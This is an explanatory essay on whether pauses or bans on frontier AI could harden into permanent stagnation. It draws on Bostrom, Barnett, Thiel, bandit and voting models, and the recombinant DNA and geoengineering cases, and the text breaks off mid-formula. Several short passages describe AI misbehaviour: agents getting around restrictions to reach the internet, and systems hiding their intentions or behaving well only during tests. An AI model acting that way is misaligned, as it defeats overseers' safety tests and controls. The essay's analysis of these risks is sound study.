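# The risk that deliberate technological restraint becomes permanent stagnation

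## What the worry is and who holds it

Governments, companies and scientists sometimes decide not to build a technology they could build. The United States gave up its biological weapons program in 1969. In 1974 molecular biologists stopped some gene-splicing experiments while they worked out safety rules. Many countries forbid human cloning. Critics usually object that society loses the technology's benefits. Some people have a larger fear, that a halt on one dangerous technology could outlive the danger, slow progress in other fields, and never end. Today most of them are thinking of frontier AI, the most capable general AI systems at a given time. They worry in particular about proposals to stop anyone from building superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field.

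### What the words mean

Imprecise terms have confused this debate. In 2023, a group of forecasters, researchers and activists publicly debated whether to pause AI. One of them, David Manheim, was surprised by how misleading the terms had been, and thought many opponents were attacking something the supporters had never suggested (quoted in *Pause For Thought*, Scott Alexander's summary on the blog Astral Codex Ten). Distinguishing five terms helps avoid this confusion.

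Restraint is a deliberate decision, by law, treaty or agreement, not to develop or use a technology that people could pursue. Dropping a project because it doesn't work is not restraint. Many cases are mixed. Nuclear-powered aircraft, for example, were abandoned because of their cost as well as worry about the risks.

A moratorium, or pause, is a restraint that the people imposing it present as temporary, with or without a fixed end date. Their stated intention is weak evidence of how long it will last. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the German government declared a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy, which became part of a plan to close every nuclear plant in the country.

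An indefinite pause has no fixed end date, so it could still end next year. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligence to kill everyone if anybody builds it soon, want a treaty of unlimited duration against it. But the philosopher Nick Bostrom points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that they also seem to favor building it eventually, after a very long delay, which makes their proposal an indefinite pause rather than a permanent ban.

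A permanent halt is a restraint that lasts as long as civilization does. Nobody can observe one, since a ban that has held for sixty years might fall in its sixty-first, so anyone who argues from past restraints to permanence is extrapolating. Legislators can't really create a permanent halt either, because their successors can repeal what they pass. The stakes also differ between a very long halt and a permanent one. Bostrom concluded in 2003 that, for people who give full weight to future generations, even a very long delay can in theory be worth it if it lowers the risk of extinction, but a permanent halt forfeits the future that the delay was supposed to protect.

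General stagnation is a lasting end to progress across the economy and science. The world could give up human cloning forever without causing general stagnation, and hardly anyone would notice the loss. War or bad institutions can also cause stagnation without any deliberate restraint.

### Four things that would all have to happen

For deliberate restraint to end in permanent stagnation, four things have to be true together:

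1. Someone imposes a restraint on a technology, and it takes hold.
2. The restraint outlasts its reason.
3. Progress stops in general, and not just in the restrained field.
4. Nothing later reverses it.

People often overlook the condition that the restraint has outlasted its reason. A restraint can last a very long time and still be right, because the danger lasts too. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no end date, and nobody calls it stagnation. A restraint has outlasted its reason only if the danger has gone, or if the danger remains but waiting now does more harm than it prevents. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is will therefore disagree about whether a given ban has outlasted its reason, even when they agree on every fact about the ban.

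Restraining one technology might stop progress in general through several mechanisms. The rule, or the habit of mind behind it, might spread from one technology to the next. Other fields might turn out to need the restrained technology in order to advance. Or the authority that enforces the ban might grow strong enough to suppress research of all kinds. Someone who finds one of these mechanisms absurd may find another plausible, and the people who hold the worry don't all have the same one in mind.

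The probability of the whole is a product, with each factor conditional on the ones before it:

P(permanent stagnation through restraint) = P(imposed) × P(outlasts its reason | imposed) × P(becomes general | outlasts) × P(never reversed | general)

With invented odds of 50% for each of the first two factors and 10% for each of the last two, the product is 0.25%. A chain of individually believable steps quickly becomes unlikely. But the factors can rise together, and the worry is strongest when they do. A world authority that could enforce a ban everywhere would make the ban more likely to outlast its reason and spread to other fields, and harder for anyone to undo. If trying to restrain AI is likely to produce such an authority, the last three factors all rise, but otherwise they stay low.

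### From Joy's relinquishment to the 2023 pause debate

The modern argument starts with Bill Joy, a cofounder of Sun Microsystems, who called for restraint in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" (Wired, 2000). He thought genetics, nanotechnology and robotics could produce things that copy themselves and that small groups could misuse. He considered escaping into space and building defensive shields, and rejected both. That left what he called relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge."

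Joy's model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, along with the later treaties on biological and chemical weapons. He hoped that also getting rid of nuclear weapons would help build "a habit of relinquishing dangerous technologies." He acknowledged that this would be hard to enforce. Companies would be doing most of the relevant work in ordinary commercial laboratories, so inspectors would need access on an unprecedented scale, online as well as in buildings, and people would resist the loss of privacy and freedom. Joy did not say how a relinquishment would end, and since he held that some knowledge is "best forgone," he presumably did not want it to. A critic could find most of the later worry in that essay, because it proposes a habit of relinquishment that could spread, relies on intrusive inspections and gives no way for the restrictions to end.

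Later that year, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000) replied in *Promise and Peril*, arguing that these developments were inevitable and that society should rely on ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. If Kurzweil was right, relinquishment would fail at the outset and so could not become permanent.

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom counted permanent stagnation among the threats to humanity's future. He sorted these threats into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. In a crunch, humanity survives but permanently loses its chance to develop much further. One of his crunches is a "misguided world government or another static social equilibrium" that stops technological progress. He imagined a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement that comes to dominate the world and uses advanced surveillance or mind control to secure itself against revolt. He added that progress might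 stop even without a world government, since many regions struggle to build institutions that support growth, and many places have stagnated or regressed for long periods.

In this story the world government comes first and the end of technological progress follows, whereas the worry today is mostly that a ban on one technology will lead to a government strong enough to enforce it. Bostrom also thought the danger small. He wrote that the probability of a crunch "seems much smaller than that of a bang," and that it should not dominate anyone's thinking unless development slowed substantially. In 2013 he rearranged the scheme and made "permanent stagnation" one of its four main classes, alongside human extinction, which gave the idea its current name.

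For two decades, mostly philosophers discussed this risk, because nobody with influence was proposing to stop a major technology worldwide. That changed in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause on training the largest AI systems. Thousands of people signed it. Yudkowsky asked for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium. Later that year, Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism, part of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, hosted the debate that Manheim took part in.

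Alexander sorted the proposals into several kinds, which differ in how they could become permanent. A six-month pause has a set end date. In what he called a surgical pause, the leading developers would wait until just before AI became dangerous, then stop for about as long as their lead over rivals allowed, so the pause would end as rivals caught up. In a regulatory pause, work stops until a government has set up an agency to approve new systems. Stagnation could follow the official pause, since a cautious regulator can approve almost nothing for decades. A total stop has no end date, though Alexander found it hard to imagine one that worked for more than a few years, and could picture it gaining a few decades at most.

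### Barnett's estimate

In that debate it was Matthew Barnett who made the case that a pause might not end. He put the chance of an indefinite pause at between 10% and 50%. That is a high number, and what it refers to is narrower than it sounds. Barnett was estimating the chance that society imposes legal restrictions that do two things:

- they hold back the spread of advanced AI for more than ten years beyond the date at which it would have spread without them;
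- they have no fixed, predictable expiration date, "without necessarily lasting forever."

He defined advanced AI as systems that can automate nearly all human intellectual labor at a running cost below $25 per hour of equivalent thinking. So if such systems would otherwise have spread in 2035, an open-ended law would count whether it held them back until 2046 or until 2300.

The estimate therefore covers whether a restraint is imposed and, to some extent, how long it lasts. It doesn't cover whether the restraint outlasts its reason, since safety might require all eleven extra years, or whether it becomes permanent or leads to general stagnation. Barnett did discuss a pause that never ends. He thought a global regime strong enough to hold back AI for centuries might rule over people who came to see technological stasis as natural and desirable, but he didn't find this particularly plausible.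 His 10 to 50% figure is a personal judgment that isn't based on a model or a count of past cases.

He saw roughly three routes to an indefinite pause. Governments could write one into law directly, out of a broad fear of AI like the fear that led to bans on human cloning and heritable changes to human genes. They could adopt a temporary pause and then extend it, as Germany did with its nuclear moratorium. Or they could regulate so strictly that nothing gets built, even though building remains legal. His example of this was nuclear power in the United States, where capacity has stayed about flat since 1990.

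The German case is a weaker example of drift than it looks. The moratorium lasted because it fitted a broader agenda of closing the plants, and the temporary pause gave an opening to people who wanted a permanent one. This is a real hazard for AI too, because many people who would support a pause care about jobs or simply dislike the technology, and would have no reason to want the pause lifted once the systems are safe. The American case shows a problem that an end date can't fix, because there was no ban to expire. Each of these restraints was confined to a single field.

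Barnett objected to an indefinite pause mainly because of what it would take to maintain one. A country that broke the pause could become enormously rich, and training gets cheaper every year, so he thought that maintaining the pause for more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state. He argued that the pause would therefore either fail or succeed by means that do lasting damage.

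### Bostrom's warning and Thiel's

Bostrom now takes the danger more seriously than he did in 2002. His paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* mostly calculates how long to wait before launching superintelligence, from the point of view of people now alive. Under many assumptions, the answer is a short delay. Near the end, he lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. The last is that a brief moratorium, presented as a chance for safety work to catch up, "calcifies into a de facto permaban," or that governments keep extending it without ever making it formally permanent.

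Bostrom gives no probability of endless postponement and says that competition among several developers would probably prevent it. He is more concerned about cases where a single actor dominates or an international body has broad discretion over timing. He also thinks a government moratorium that officials adopt for practical reasons is less likely to last too long than one that grows out of a mass movement against AI, which could stigmatize the idea of superintelligence.

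Peter Thiel, the investor who cofounded PayPal and the data company Palantir, holds the most political version of the worry and puts it in religious terms. In June 2025 he told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that people's "default political solution" to existential risks is "one-world governance" (quoted at more length in *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*, on the investor Joe Lonsdale's blog). In his account, the Antichrist would take over the world by talking "nonstop" about Armageddon and existential risk and presenting them as what must be regulated. In the same interview, he called a one-world state "another type of a bad singularity" that belongs in any discussion of existential risk (also quoted in The New World's *Peter Thiel and the Antichrist*). When the interviewer Peter Robinson read him a line from Bostrom about the need for effective global governance, Thiel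 said his thesis was that the old slogan "one world or none" and the choice between Antichrist and Armageddon are "somehow the same" (transcript in The Singju Post's *Apocalypse Now*).

Thiel's views include an argument that doesn't depend on theology. *EA as Antichrist*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that explains his views without endorsing them, sets it out roughly as follows. A movement that promises peace and safety will produce a stagnant global state. AI is the only promising technology for avoiding stagnation, so regulating it does far more harm than regulating anything else would. Stagnation then leads to conflict, because people will compete over limited resources. Society should therefore accept more risk from new technology in exchange for growth.

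Thiel's argument depends mostly on the claim that AI is the only way out of stagnation. If that is true, a ban on AI alone could cause general stagnation, even if no other technology were restricted. If medicine, energy or materials science can keep advancing without frontier AI, a ban would slow progress but not stop it. Thiel also treats a treaty on AI training as nearly the same thing as a world state. He doesn't explain how one would turn into the other, which is the step that most needs an argument.

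By July 2026 Thiel had made the connection to AI policy explicit. In an essay for the religious journal First Things, he and Sam Wolfe described an Antichrist who looks like a benevolent administrator. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in Fortune, in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, that Thiel casts AI safety researchers and climate activists as unwittingly helping to build the machinery a future ruler would need, including coordinated AI moratoriums. Lichtenberg observes that this Antichrist closely resembles everyone who wants to regulate Thiel's investments, and that the framing closes off debate because nobody can negotiate the details of a rule said to serve the Antichrist. Both points are fair, but they don't settle whether a moratorium could lead to stagnation, and Barnett and Bostrom reach a milder form of the same concern without religious premises.

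Alexander shares part of the worry, though he supports short, carefully designed pauses. In 2023 he put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%. But he also thought that if AI never came, humanity would more likely than not be dead or in steep decline within a hundred years. Much of this worry is about engineered pandemics. The rest is about economic stagnation, falling birth rates and decaying institutions, which he expects new technology to rescue us from if it isn't banned.

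### Why many people doubt it

The main reply is that a ban would be incomplete and would not last. Alexander thinks it silly to worry about world dictatorship here, because the problem with global treaties is that countries don't sign them or they don't work. Countries outside an AI ban would carry on, better methods and chips would let smaller groups train strong systems, and voters would turn against the ban once it restricted their laptops. When he limited the computing power in a forecasting model, he could delay its date for transformative AI only from 2040 to 2070. Manheim accepted that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade but did not believe that a policy everyone agreed had become irrelevant would stay in place indefinitely. Other doubters point out that the rest of society can keep progressing when one field halts, as the researcher Jeffrey Heninger has argued about AI.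 Alexander was only somewhat reassured, though, because people a hundred years ago would have said that California could never effectively ban building houses without a hypercompetent police state.

### What people are proposing in late 2026

The proposals now before legislatures go well beyond a six-month pause. On September 3, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a halt in *Pause AI Development NOW* (2026), after more than a thousand OpenAI agents got around their restrictions and reached the internet. Twenty days later, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports, he introduced a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that lawmakers in Britain are also pursuing a ban. In *Governments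 Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), the campaigner Andrea Miotti urges governments to act before another warning shot. World leaders at the United Nations made a looser request in September, for pacing and coordination. Anthony Aguirre welcomed it on behalf of the Future of Life Institute in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026), but pressed for practical measures. A later Congress could repeal the American ban, so in the terms used here it would be an indefinite pause on one kind of AI in one country.

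## How a ban can block the evidence that would end it

People usually expect a restraint to end when somebody shows that the technology is safe or works out how to make it safe. Both require evidence, much of which comes from working with the technology. If a ban also forbids this work, people may keep the beliefs they held when it began, whether or not they were right. So a restraint can outlast its reason even if nobody involved is careless or seeking power.

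### The two-armed bandit

Economists and statisticians study this problem using a "two-armed bandit," an imaginary slot machine with two arms. One arm pays a known amount, and the only way to learn what the other pays is to pull it. A gambler who gives up on the unknown arm therefore stops learning about it.

Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, applied this to a seller who doesn't know how readily customers will buy at each of several prices. The seller tries them out and eventually settles on one for good, and it can be the wrong one. A run of reluctant customers can make the better price look bad, and once the seller drops it, there are no more sales at that price to correct the impression. This can happen even if the seller follows the best possible strategy, because at some point further trials cost more than they are likely to gain.

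Strulovici (2009), in *Learning While Voting*, uses a version that is easy to calculate. The known option pays *s* per year. The unknown option, if it is good, pays out at random moments and averages *g* per year, which is more than *s*. If it is bad, it never pays anything. Let *p* be the decision-maker's belief that it is good. A single payoff proves that it is, and *p* falls for as long as none arrives. Someone who cares only about the present gives up when *p* drops below *s/g*. A more patient person continues for longer, because a discovery would be useful for years, and gives up at

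p* = μs / (μg + g − s)

where μ is the rate at which the person discounts the future, divided by the rate at which a good option produces payoffs.

Suppose that *g* is twice *s*, μ is 0.1 and belief starts at 70%. The impatient person stops when it falls to 50%, and the patient one when it falls to about 8%. A good option might, by bad luck, yield nothing before then, and the chance of abandoning it is 43% for the impatient person and about 4% for the patient one. The mistake is permanent because *p* stops changing when the trials stop. Strulovici mainly studies groups that vote, which in the basic model give up sooner than a single decision-maker would.

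Two features of these models limit how well they apply to dangerous technologies. First, they assume that a bad arm at worst pays nothing. If one pull might kill the gambler, never pulling can be the right choice, even though the gambler then learns nothing about the arm. Second, they assume that all the evidence comes from pulling the arm, whereas people can learn about a banned technology from theory, related technologies, or a country that didn't ban it. A real ban therefore prevents all further learning only if these other sources stop providing evidence too.

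### A worked example

Suppose a government will allow a technology once it is 90% likely to be safe, and the current estimate is 70%. Under a total ban with no outside evidence, the estimate will still be 70% in fifty years, so society will never use the technology even if it is safe.

Now suppose that the law permits contained tests. A safe technology always passes, and an unsafe one passes half the time. By Bayes' rule, one pass raises the probability of safety to

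0.70 / (0.70 + 0.30 × 0.5) = 82%

A second pass raises the probability that the technology is safe to 90.3%, and the government lifts the ban. A single failure would have proved the technology unsafe. One in four unsafe technologies passes both tests, so 9.7% of the technologies approved this way would be unsafe, just under the 10% that a 90% threshold allows.

The number of tests depends on the threshold and on how good the tests are. Starting from 70%, these are the passes in a row that it would take:

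| Chance that an unsafe technology passes one test | To reach 90% | To reach 99% | To reach 99.9% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| 90% | 13 | 36 | 58 |
| 100% | never | never | never |

With good tests, even a very strict threshold takes only seven more passes than a lenient one. Weak tests are a bigger obstacle, and a test that every unsafe technology passes provides no more evidence of safety than a total ban. The table's figures also depend on each test having an independent chance of catching a fault. If every test misses the same flaw, 58 passes provide no more evidence than one.

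### Who has to prove what

In practice the threshold depends on who bears the burden of proof. Under the precautionary principle, society should act against serious possible harms before the science is settled. In its mild form, as in the 1992 Rio Declaration, this means only that governments shouldn't use scientific uncertainty as an excuse to delay protecting the environment. In 1998, scientists and activists meeting at Wingspread, Wisconsin, set out a stricter form that puts the burden of proof on a technology's proponents.

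At 70%, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. If a regulator must prove danger, it will probably fail and the technology will go on sale, but if a developer must prove safety, it will fail too and the technology will stay off the market. Society keeps learning about a technology on sale from ordinary use, sometimes because people get hurt, but it learns about one kept off the market only through the tests the law allows.

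A high threshold can be reasonable. If a safe technology would bring a benefit *B* and an unsafe one would do harm *L*, allowing it makes sense when *p*, the probability that it is safe, is greater than *L/(L + B)*. A 90% threshold fits a harm nine times as large as the benefit, and a 99.9% threshold fits one 999 times as large. Anyone who thinks frontier AI could kill everyone has a consistent reason to demand a lot of proof. A heavy burden of proof doesn't have to stop learning, either. An American company can't sell a new drug until it has shown regulators that the drug is safe and effective, but the law lets it run supervised trials on volunteers first, and new drugs reach the market every year.

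Barnett argued that AI companies might have no convincing trial to run. People worry that an AI system could hide its intentions even under close inspection, and such a system belongs in the bottom row of the table. Interpretability is the effort to work out what an AI system is doing from its internal workings. Barnett doubted that companies could prove their systems safe without a breakthrough in that field, whether in six months, in decades, or perhaps even in centuries.

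Much of this depends on the word "prove." Strict proof means a threshold of 100%. No number of passes in the table would reach that, and no drug or airplane has ever met it. A legislature could ask for 99% instead. But Barnett was describing a real demand, since Manheim, arguing with him, wanted restrictions to continue forever on any system that nobody could show, fairly rigorously, to be safe. The possibility of deception is one of the best reasons for stopping, but it also weakens the tests that would justify starting again.

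### Evidence that arrives with the finished system

How much evidence a ban blocks depends on when that evidence would have come. Bostrom models this for AI, starting when a developer has a fully capable system but hasn't yet released it at scale. The initial chance that a launch would end in catastrophe is 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99%. The developer treats all seven as equally likely, so the average is 50%. Safety work then reduces the risk very fast for some weeks or months, still fast for about a year, and slowly after that. Each time safety work cuts the risk by another fifth, the developer tests the system, which fails with a probability equal to its current risk.

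By the first test, safety work has lowered the average risk from 50% to 40%. A pass lowers the estimate to about 24%, and a failure raises it to about 64%. The developer then decides whether to launch or keep working. Under the best policy, which Bostrom calculated numerically, the developer typically launches within a year or two, unless the system was very dangerous to begin with, in which case failed tests lead to a longer wait. The tests identify the terrible systems but can't reliably tell a 10% risk from a 20% one.

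The learning trap depends on the assumption that safety research advances fastest once the capable system exists. Before then, researchers have only theory and weaker systems to work with, and Bostrom assumes that they make moderate progress. Afterwards, they can study the system directly and use it to help with the research. He calls the resulting burst of progress a "safety windfall." If he is right, a ban that stops developers before they build such a system cuts off the best evidence, no matter how long the ban lasts.

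But he assumes the windfall rather than deriving it. In his model, a system can do harm only once somebody launches it, so testing is safe. Yudkowsky and Soares would reject that, since they regard building the system as the fatal step. He also assumes that riskier systems fail tests more often. A system that recognized a test and behaved well until it was over would pass far too often, leaving its developer with plenty of misleading evidence that it was safe.

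### Can a ban exempt safety research?

Manheim thought a moratorium could exempt research. Experts would study AI, conclude that particular kinds were safe in particular situations, and allow those. He compared this to banning nuclear tests while letting laboratories do the research needed for better nuclear power plants.

Nuclear history suggests that some research can continue under a ban. The 1963 treaty banned nuclear explosions in the air, under water and in space, but reactor research carried on because designing a reactor doesn't require setting off a bomb. Weapons scientists also kept learning after the United States stopped explosive testing in 1992, using computer simulations and laboratory experiments to check its aging warheads. But they already had data from more than a thousand explosions to check the simulations against.

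The comparison fits AI less well because a reactor and a bomb are different machines, whereas the AI that could cure diseases and the AI that people fear may be the same system. Someone has to build a frontier system before anyone can study how safe it is, and once it exists, thieves can copy it. An exemption that captured Bostrom's windfall would have to let at least one laboratory do most of what the ban forbids.

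A legislature could more easily exempt research on existing models and on systems built for a single purpose, which is closer to what Manheim described. The value of this research would depend on how well its results carry over to stronger systems, which nobody can check without one. Some proposals would allow even less. Bostrom says that Yudkowsky and Soares also want to ban research into better AI algorithms. That would probably prohibit some safety research, since a method that makes AI more reliable often makes it more useful too.

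### Recombinant DNA

The best-known moratorium in science did not block the evidence needed to end it. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Their usual host was *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut, and some feared that an altered strain could escape and spread cancer genes or antibiotic resistance.

In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance. The other would copy DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumors. Scientists complied, as far as anyone knows. Other research in the field continued, so laboratories kept gaining experience with the basic technique.

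In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California. They agreed to resume most recombinant DNA research under containment that matched the estimated risk, and to keep deferring the most dangerous experiments. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this agreement into detailed rules, with four levels of laboratory ranging from an ordinary bench to a sealed facility. For riskier work, the rules also required weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory.

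The rules allowed an experiment to test the danger. Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and their colleagues at the NIH put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumors in mice, into *E. coli* and exposed mice to the bacteria. If the fears were right, the mice should have caught the virus. They almost never did, and the viral DNA was far less infectious inside bacteria than the virus was on its own. The team could not start until a laboratory with the highest level of containment was available, so the precautions delayed the evidence but did not block it.

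The NIH substantially loosened its rules in January 1979, four and a half years after Berg's letter, and loosened them several more times after that. By the early 1980s, the rules exempted most experiments. Human insulin made by bacteria went on sale in 1982.

The mouse experiment explains only part of the relaxation, since Rowe and Martin's team published in March 1979, after the first big relaxation had taken effect. Specialists in gut bacteria had probably done more. At a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977, they concluded that the standard laboratory strain, after decades in culture, was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. Years of work without a known outbreak also helped, and that record could exist only because the work had continued. The biologists who called for the moratorium also wanted to do the experiments themselves, so they had a strong reason to look for evidence that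 would let them.

### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, for example by releasing particles into the stratosphere or spraying sea salt to brighten clouds. No international law forbids it. Outdoor research has been restrained mostly by protests, nervous hosts and cautious funders.

The proposed experiments have been tiny. Physics Today's *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* gives the example of releasing about a kilogram of particles, far less than a plane emits on one flight. Even so, three teams had to cancel, according to SRM360's *Outdoor SRM Experiments*, a 2025 survey of the field:

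- In 2012 the British SPICE project gave up a plan to spray water from a hose held up by a balloon, one kilometer high. Campaigners had opposed it, but SRM360 attributes the cancellation to a patent held by two of the researchers. Physics World's *Geoengineering balloon trial cancelled* adds that the team was tired of waiting, and that some members feared the patent would give opponents ammunition.
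- In 2021 the organizers of a Harvard project called SCoPEx dropped a balloon flight in northern Sweden. It was only meant to find out whether the balloon could later carry the equipment for releasing particles. SRM360 thinks opposition from the Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people, may have been part of the reason. Harvard abandoned the project in 2024, as the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* records.
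- In 2024 a University of Washington team began spraying sea salt from a retired aircraft carrier in Alameda, California. The city council had learned of the project from the New York Times, and within about two months it voted unanimously to stop it.

Opposition clearly stopped one small experiment, probably helped to stop another, and played a smaller part in the third. Others went ahead. SRM360 counts nine outdoor activities in all, though few were clearly solar geoengineering experiments. One was a company releasing sulfur dioxide from weather balloons to sell "cooling credits." This is a poor way to collect evidence, because serious teams that asked for permission could be stopped while a startup simply went ahead.

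Scientists kept learning without outdoor experiments, using computer models, indoor tests and observations of volcanoes. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo spread reflective particles through the stratosphere and slightly cooled the planet. ARIA, the British research agency that funds the largest current program of experiments, argues in *Exploring Climate Cooling* that models and indoor tests can't fully answer some of the important questions.

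Outdoor research has since picked up. ARIA's program has a budget of £56.8 million and includes five outdoor experiments. The first began in January 2026 in northern Canada, where a team is pumping seawater onto Arctic ice to thicken it. Another team hopes to charge a patch of fog the size of a football field in the winter of 2027. A British test of seawater spray won't start before 2028 and still needs more money and local support. ARIA requires each experiment's effects to fade within 24 hours or be fully reversible, and an independent assessment must be published before work begins. Its researchers have also promised to make any patents free for research use, which should prevent a repeat of SPICE's problem. Funding for the whole field almost tripled in 2025, mostly with public money, according to *Geoengineering the stratosphere* by Geoengineering Monitor, a group that campaigns against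 the technology.

By 2025, more than 30 American states had considered banning solar geoengineering, often in bills that lumped it together with cloud seeding and conspiracy theories about aircraft trails. The European Commission's scientific advisers proposed a moratorium closer to the Asilomar approach, which would bar deployment and large outdoor experiments but still permit small, controlled ones.

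Copying Asilomar may not work as well here. Rowe and Martin could test the central fear about recombinant DNA in a sealed building. Releasing a kilogram of particles into the stratosphere can show how they behave there, but not what decades of spraying would do to the monsoon. Many opponents also have objections that no physical test could answer. They fear that the technology will become an excuse not to cut emissions, or that one country will use it without asking the others. SRM360 reports that some governance experts think people oppose "the symbolic act of going outside," which makes the prospect feel more real.

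Experiments can be as useful to a technology's opponents as to its supporters, because the results may count against it. Changemakr Asia's *US-based nonprofit Arctic Ice Project has cancelled tests in Alaska* reports that the Arctic Ice Project, which wanted to scatter reflective silica particles over parts of the Arctic Ocean, shut down partly because its own tests pointed to risks to the food chain.

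By late 2026 the main question about solar geoengineering was still open. A scientist told a panel in New York that it has no "showstopper" risks. Gruener (2026), in *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question*, is more cautious. She writes that six decades after the first papers, nobody can say whether the world could ever responsibly use stratospheric particles or should rule them out. She blames this less on opposition than on researchers and funders, who have pursued separate questions with no shared plan for reaching a decision. This suggests that a field can fail to learn for decades even when bans play little part. Her remedy is a program of 45 research activities.

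Yet the experiments are restarting, and changing payoffs may be the reason. In the bandit model, a decision to stop is final because the payoffs are fixed. In the real world, doing without a technology can become more harmful over time. As the planet warms, the payoff of the known option, *s*, falls, and so does the belief needed to justify another trial. People can therefore go back to the unknown option without having learned anything new about it. They may also go back for less cautious reasons. Lazard (2026) argues in *Planetary Power* that governments and companies increasingly approach geoengineering as a way to gain a strategic edge, while the rules lag behind.

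## How voting rules and postponement keep a restraint in place

Even when there is good evidence for ending a restraint, somebody with authority has to act on it. The rules determine how many people must agree and what happens if they can't, and this can matter more than how many people want the restraint lifted.

### The same ban under opposite rules

Suppose 100 states have a treaty that bans some technology, and 70 of them now want to lift the ban. If lifting it takes 75 votes, the ban stays, because 26 states can block the change and 30 still support the ban.

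If the ban instead expires every five years unless 75 states vote to renew it, it lapses with 30 in favor, and even with 74. With anywhere from 26 to 74 states in favor, the ban survives under the first rule and ends under this one, without any state changing its position.

As a rough test for real cases, a supermajority rule explains a ban's survival only if most members want to end it. A simple majority vote would also keep a ban that most members still want.

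A high voting threshold for lifting a ban makes restrictions easier to add than to remove only if imposing the ban takes fewer votes. If both require the same large majority, the rule protects whatever is already in place, including the freedom to use a technology. The danger is that a ban adopted in a moment of alarm could continue even after most of the states that voted for it had reconsidered. Still, a high threshold for lifting a ban makes sense when a mistake would be irreversible. If a bare majority lifted a ban on a dangerous pathogen for a single year and an epidemic followed, no later vote could undo it.

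### How a majority can vote against its own gain

Even under simple majority rule, voters may keep a ban that most of them would be better off without. Governments often turn down reforms that economists expect to make a country richer. Fernandez and Rodrik (1991) argue in *Resistance to Reform* that this happens because many people can't tell in advance whether they will be among the winners.

In their example, 60% of people work in an industry that a reform would shrink, and 40% in one that it would expand. After the reform, 60% would be better off by 0.2 each and 40% worse off by 0.2 each, a net gain of 0.04 per person. The winners would be everyone in the expanding industry, plus a third of the people in the shrinking one, who would move to the expanding industry and do well. If everyone knew in advance whether they would gain or lose, the reform would pass with 60% of the vote.

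But the people in the shrinking industry know only that one in three of them will win. Each of them therefore expects

(1/3 × 0.2) − (2/3 × 0.2) = −0.067

and all of them vote no, so the reform fails with 40%. None of this requires timid or irrational voters. They can all know that a majority would be happy with the reform afterward, and it still fails.

Voters can also make the opposite mistake. In a second example, 90% of people start in the losing industry, and each expects a small gain of 0.015, so the reform passes. Once it takes effect, 70% of the population has lost by it, and they can vote to repeal it. People learn how the reform affects them only if it passes, so an electorate that has refused it once will keep refusing. These voters resemble the gambler who stops pulling the unknown arm, except that they already know how the country as a whole would do.

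Fernandez and Rodrik thought this could explain a puzzle about trade. Authoritarian governments in Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey opened their economies against the wishes of business, and business later became the strongest defender of the new policies.

Lifting a ban on a technology that changes who earns what would be such a reform. If a country had banned AI that could do most office work, few office workers could know whether lifting the ban would leave them richer or unemployed. The government could promise to compensate the losers, but Fernandez and Rodrik point out that a majority might later break the promise. The model applies less well if voters can watch what happens in a country without the ban, or if they care about more than their own income.

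It also predicts resistance to banning something already in wide use, since the ban is then the reform. Once a government has lifted a ban, people may build their lives around the technology. The economist Antonio Ciccone made this point about reforms in general in a comment also titled *Resistance to Reform* (2004). People move into the activities that gain from a reform, and then vote to keep it even if they would have opposed it at the start.

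### Always next year

A restraint can also last because the people in charge keep putting off the decision. Bostrom describes two theoretical ways this could happen with superintelligence.

One way postponement can keep a restraint in place depends on how people weigh immediate burdens against distant ones. Bostrom's example is a person who has resolved to go swimming but balks at the cold water. A constant discount rate could explain this only if it were something like 50% per minute, which would be absurd for any other decision. People seem to discount steeply over short periods and much less over long ones.

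A hypothetical example shows how this could postpone a launch forever. Suppose a launch brings an immediate harm of 10 and a benefit of 30 five years later, and people divide each by one plus the number of years until it arrives. For a launch today, the harm counts for 10 and the benefit for 5, so they refuse. For a launch ten years from now, the harm counts for 0.9 and the benefit for 1.9, so they approve. They will sincerely support any date more than 18 months away, then back out when it gets closer. With a constant discount rate, they would never reverse themselves, because delaying the launch would shrink the harm and the benefit in the same proportion.

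Postponement can also continue when everyone is consistent. The people who control the decision may usually be neither very old nor very sick, so they personally gain from waiting a few decades for a safer launch. By then, a new group has replaced them and has its own reasons to wait.

Replacing the decision-makers is not enough to cause endless delay, though, as the simplest version of Bostrom's own model shows. It counts only the life expectancy of people now alive, and launching becomes worthwhile when the risk of catastrophe falls to

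p = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

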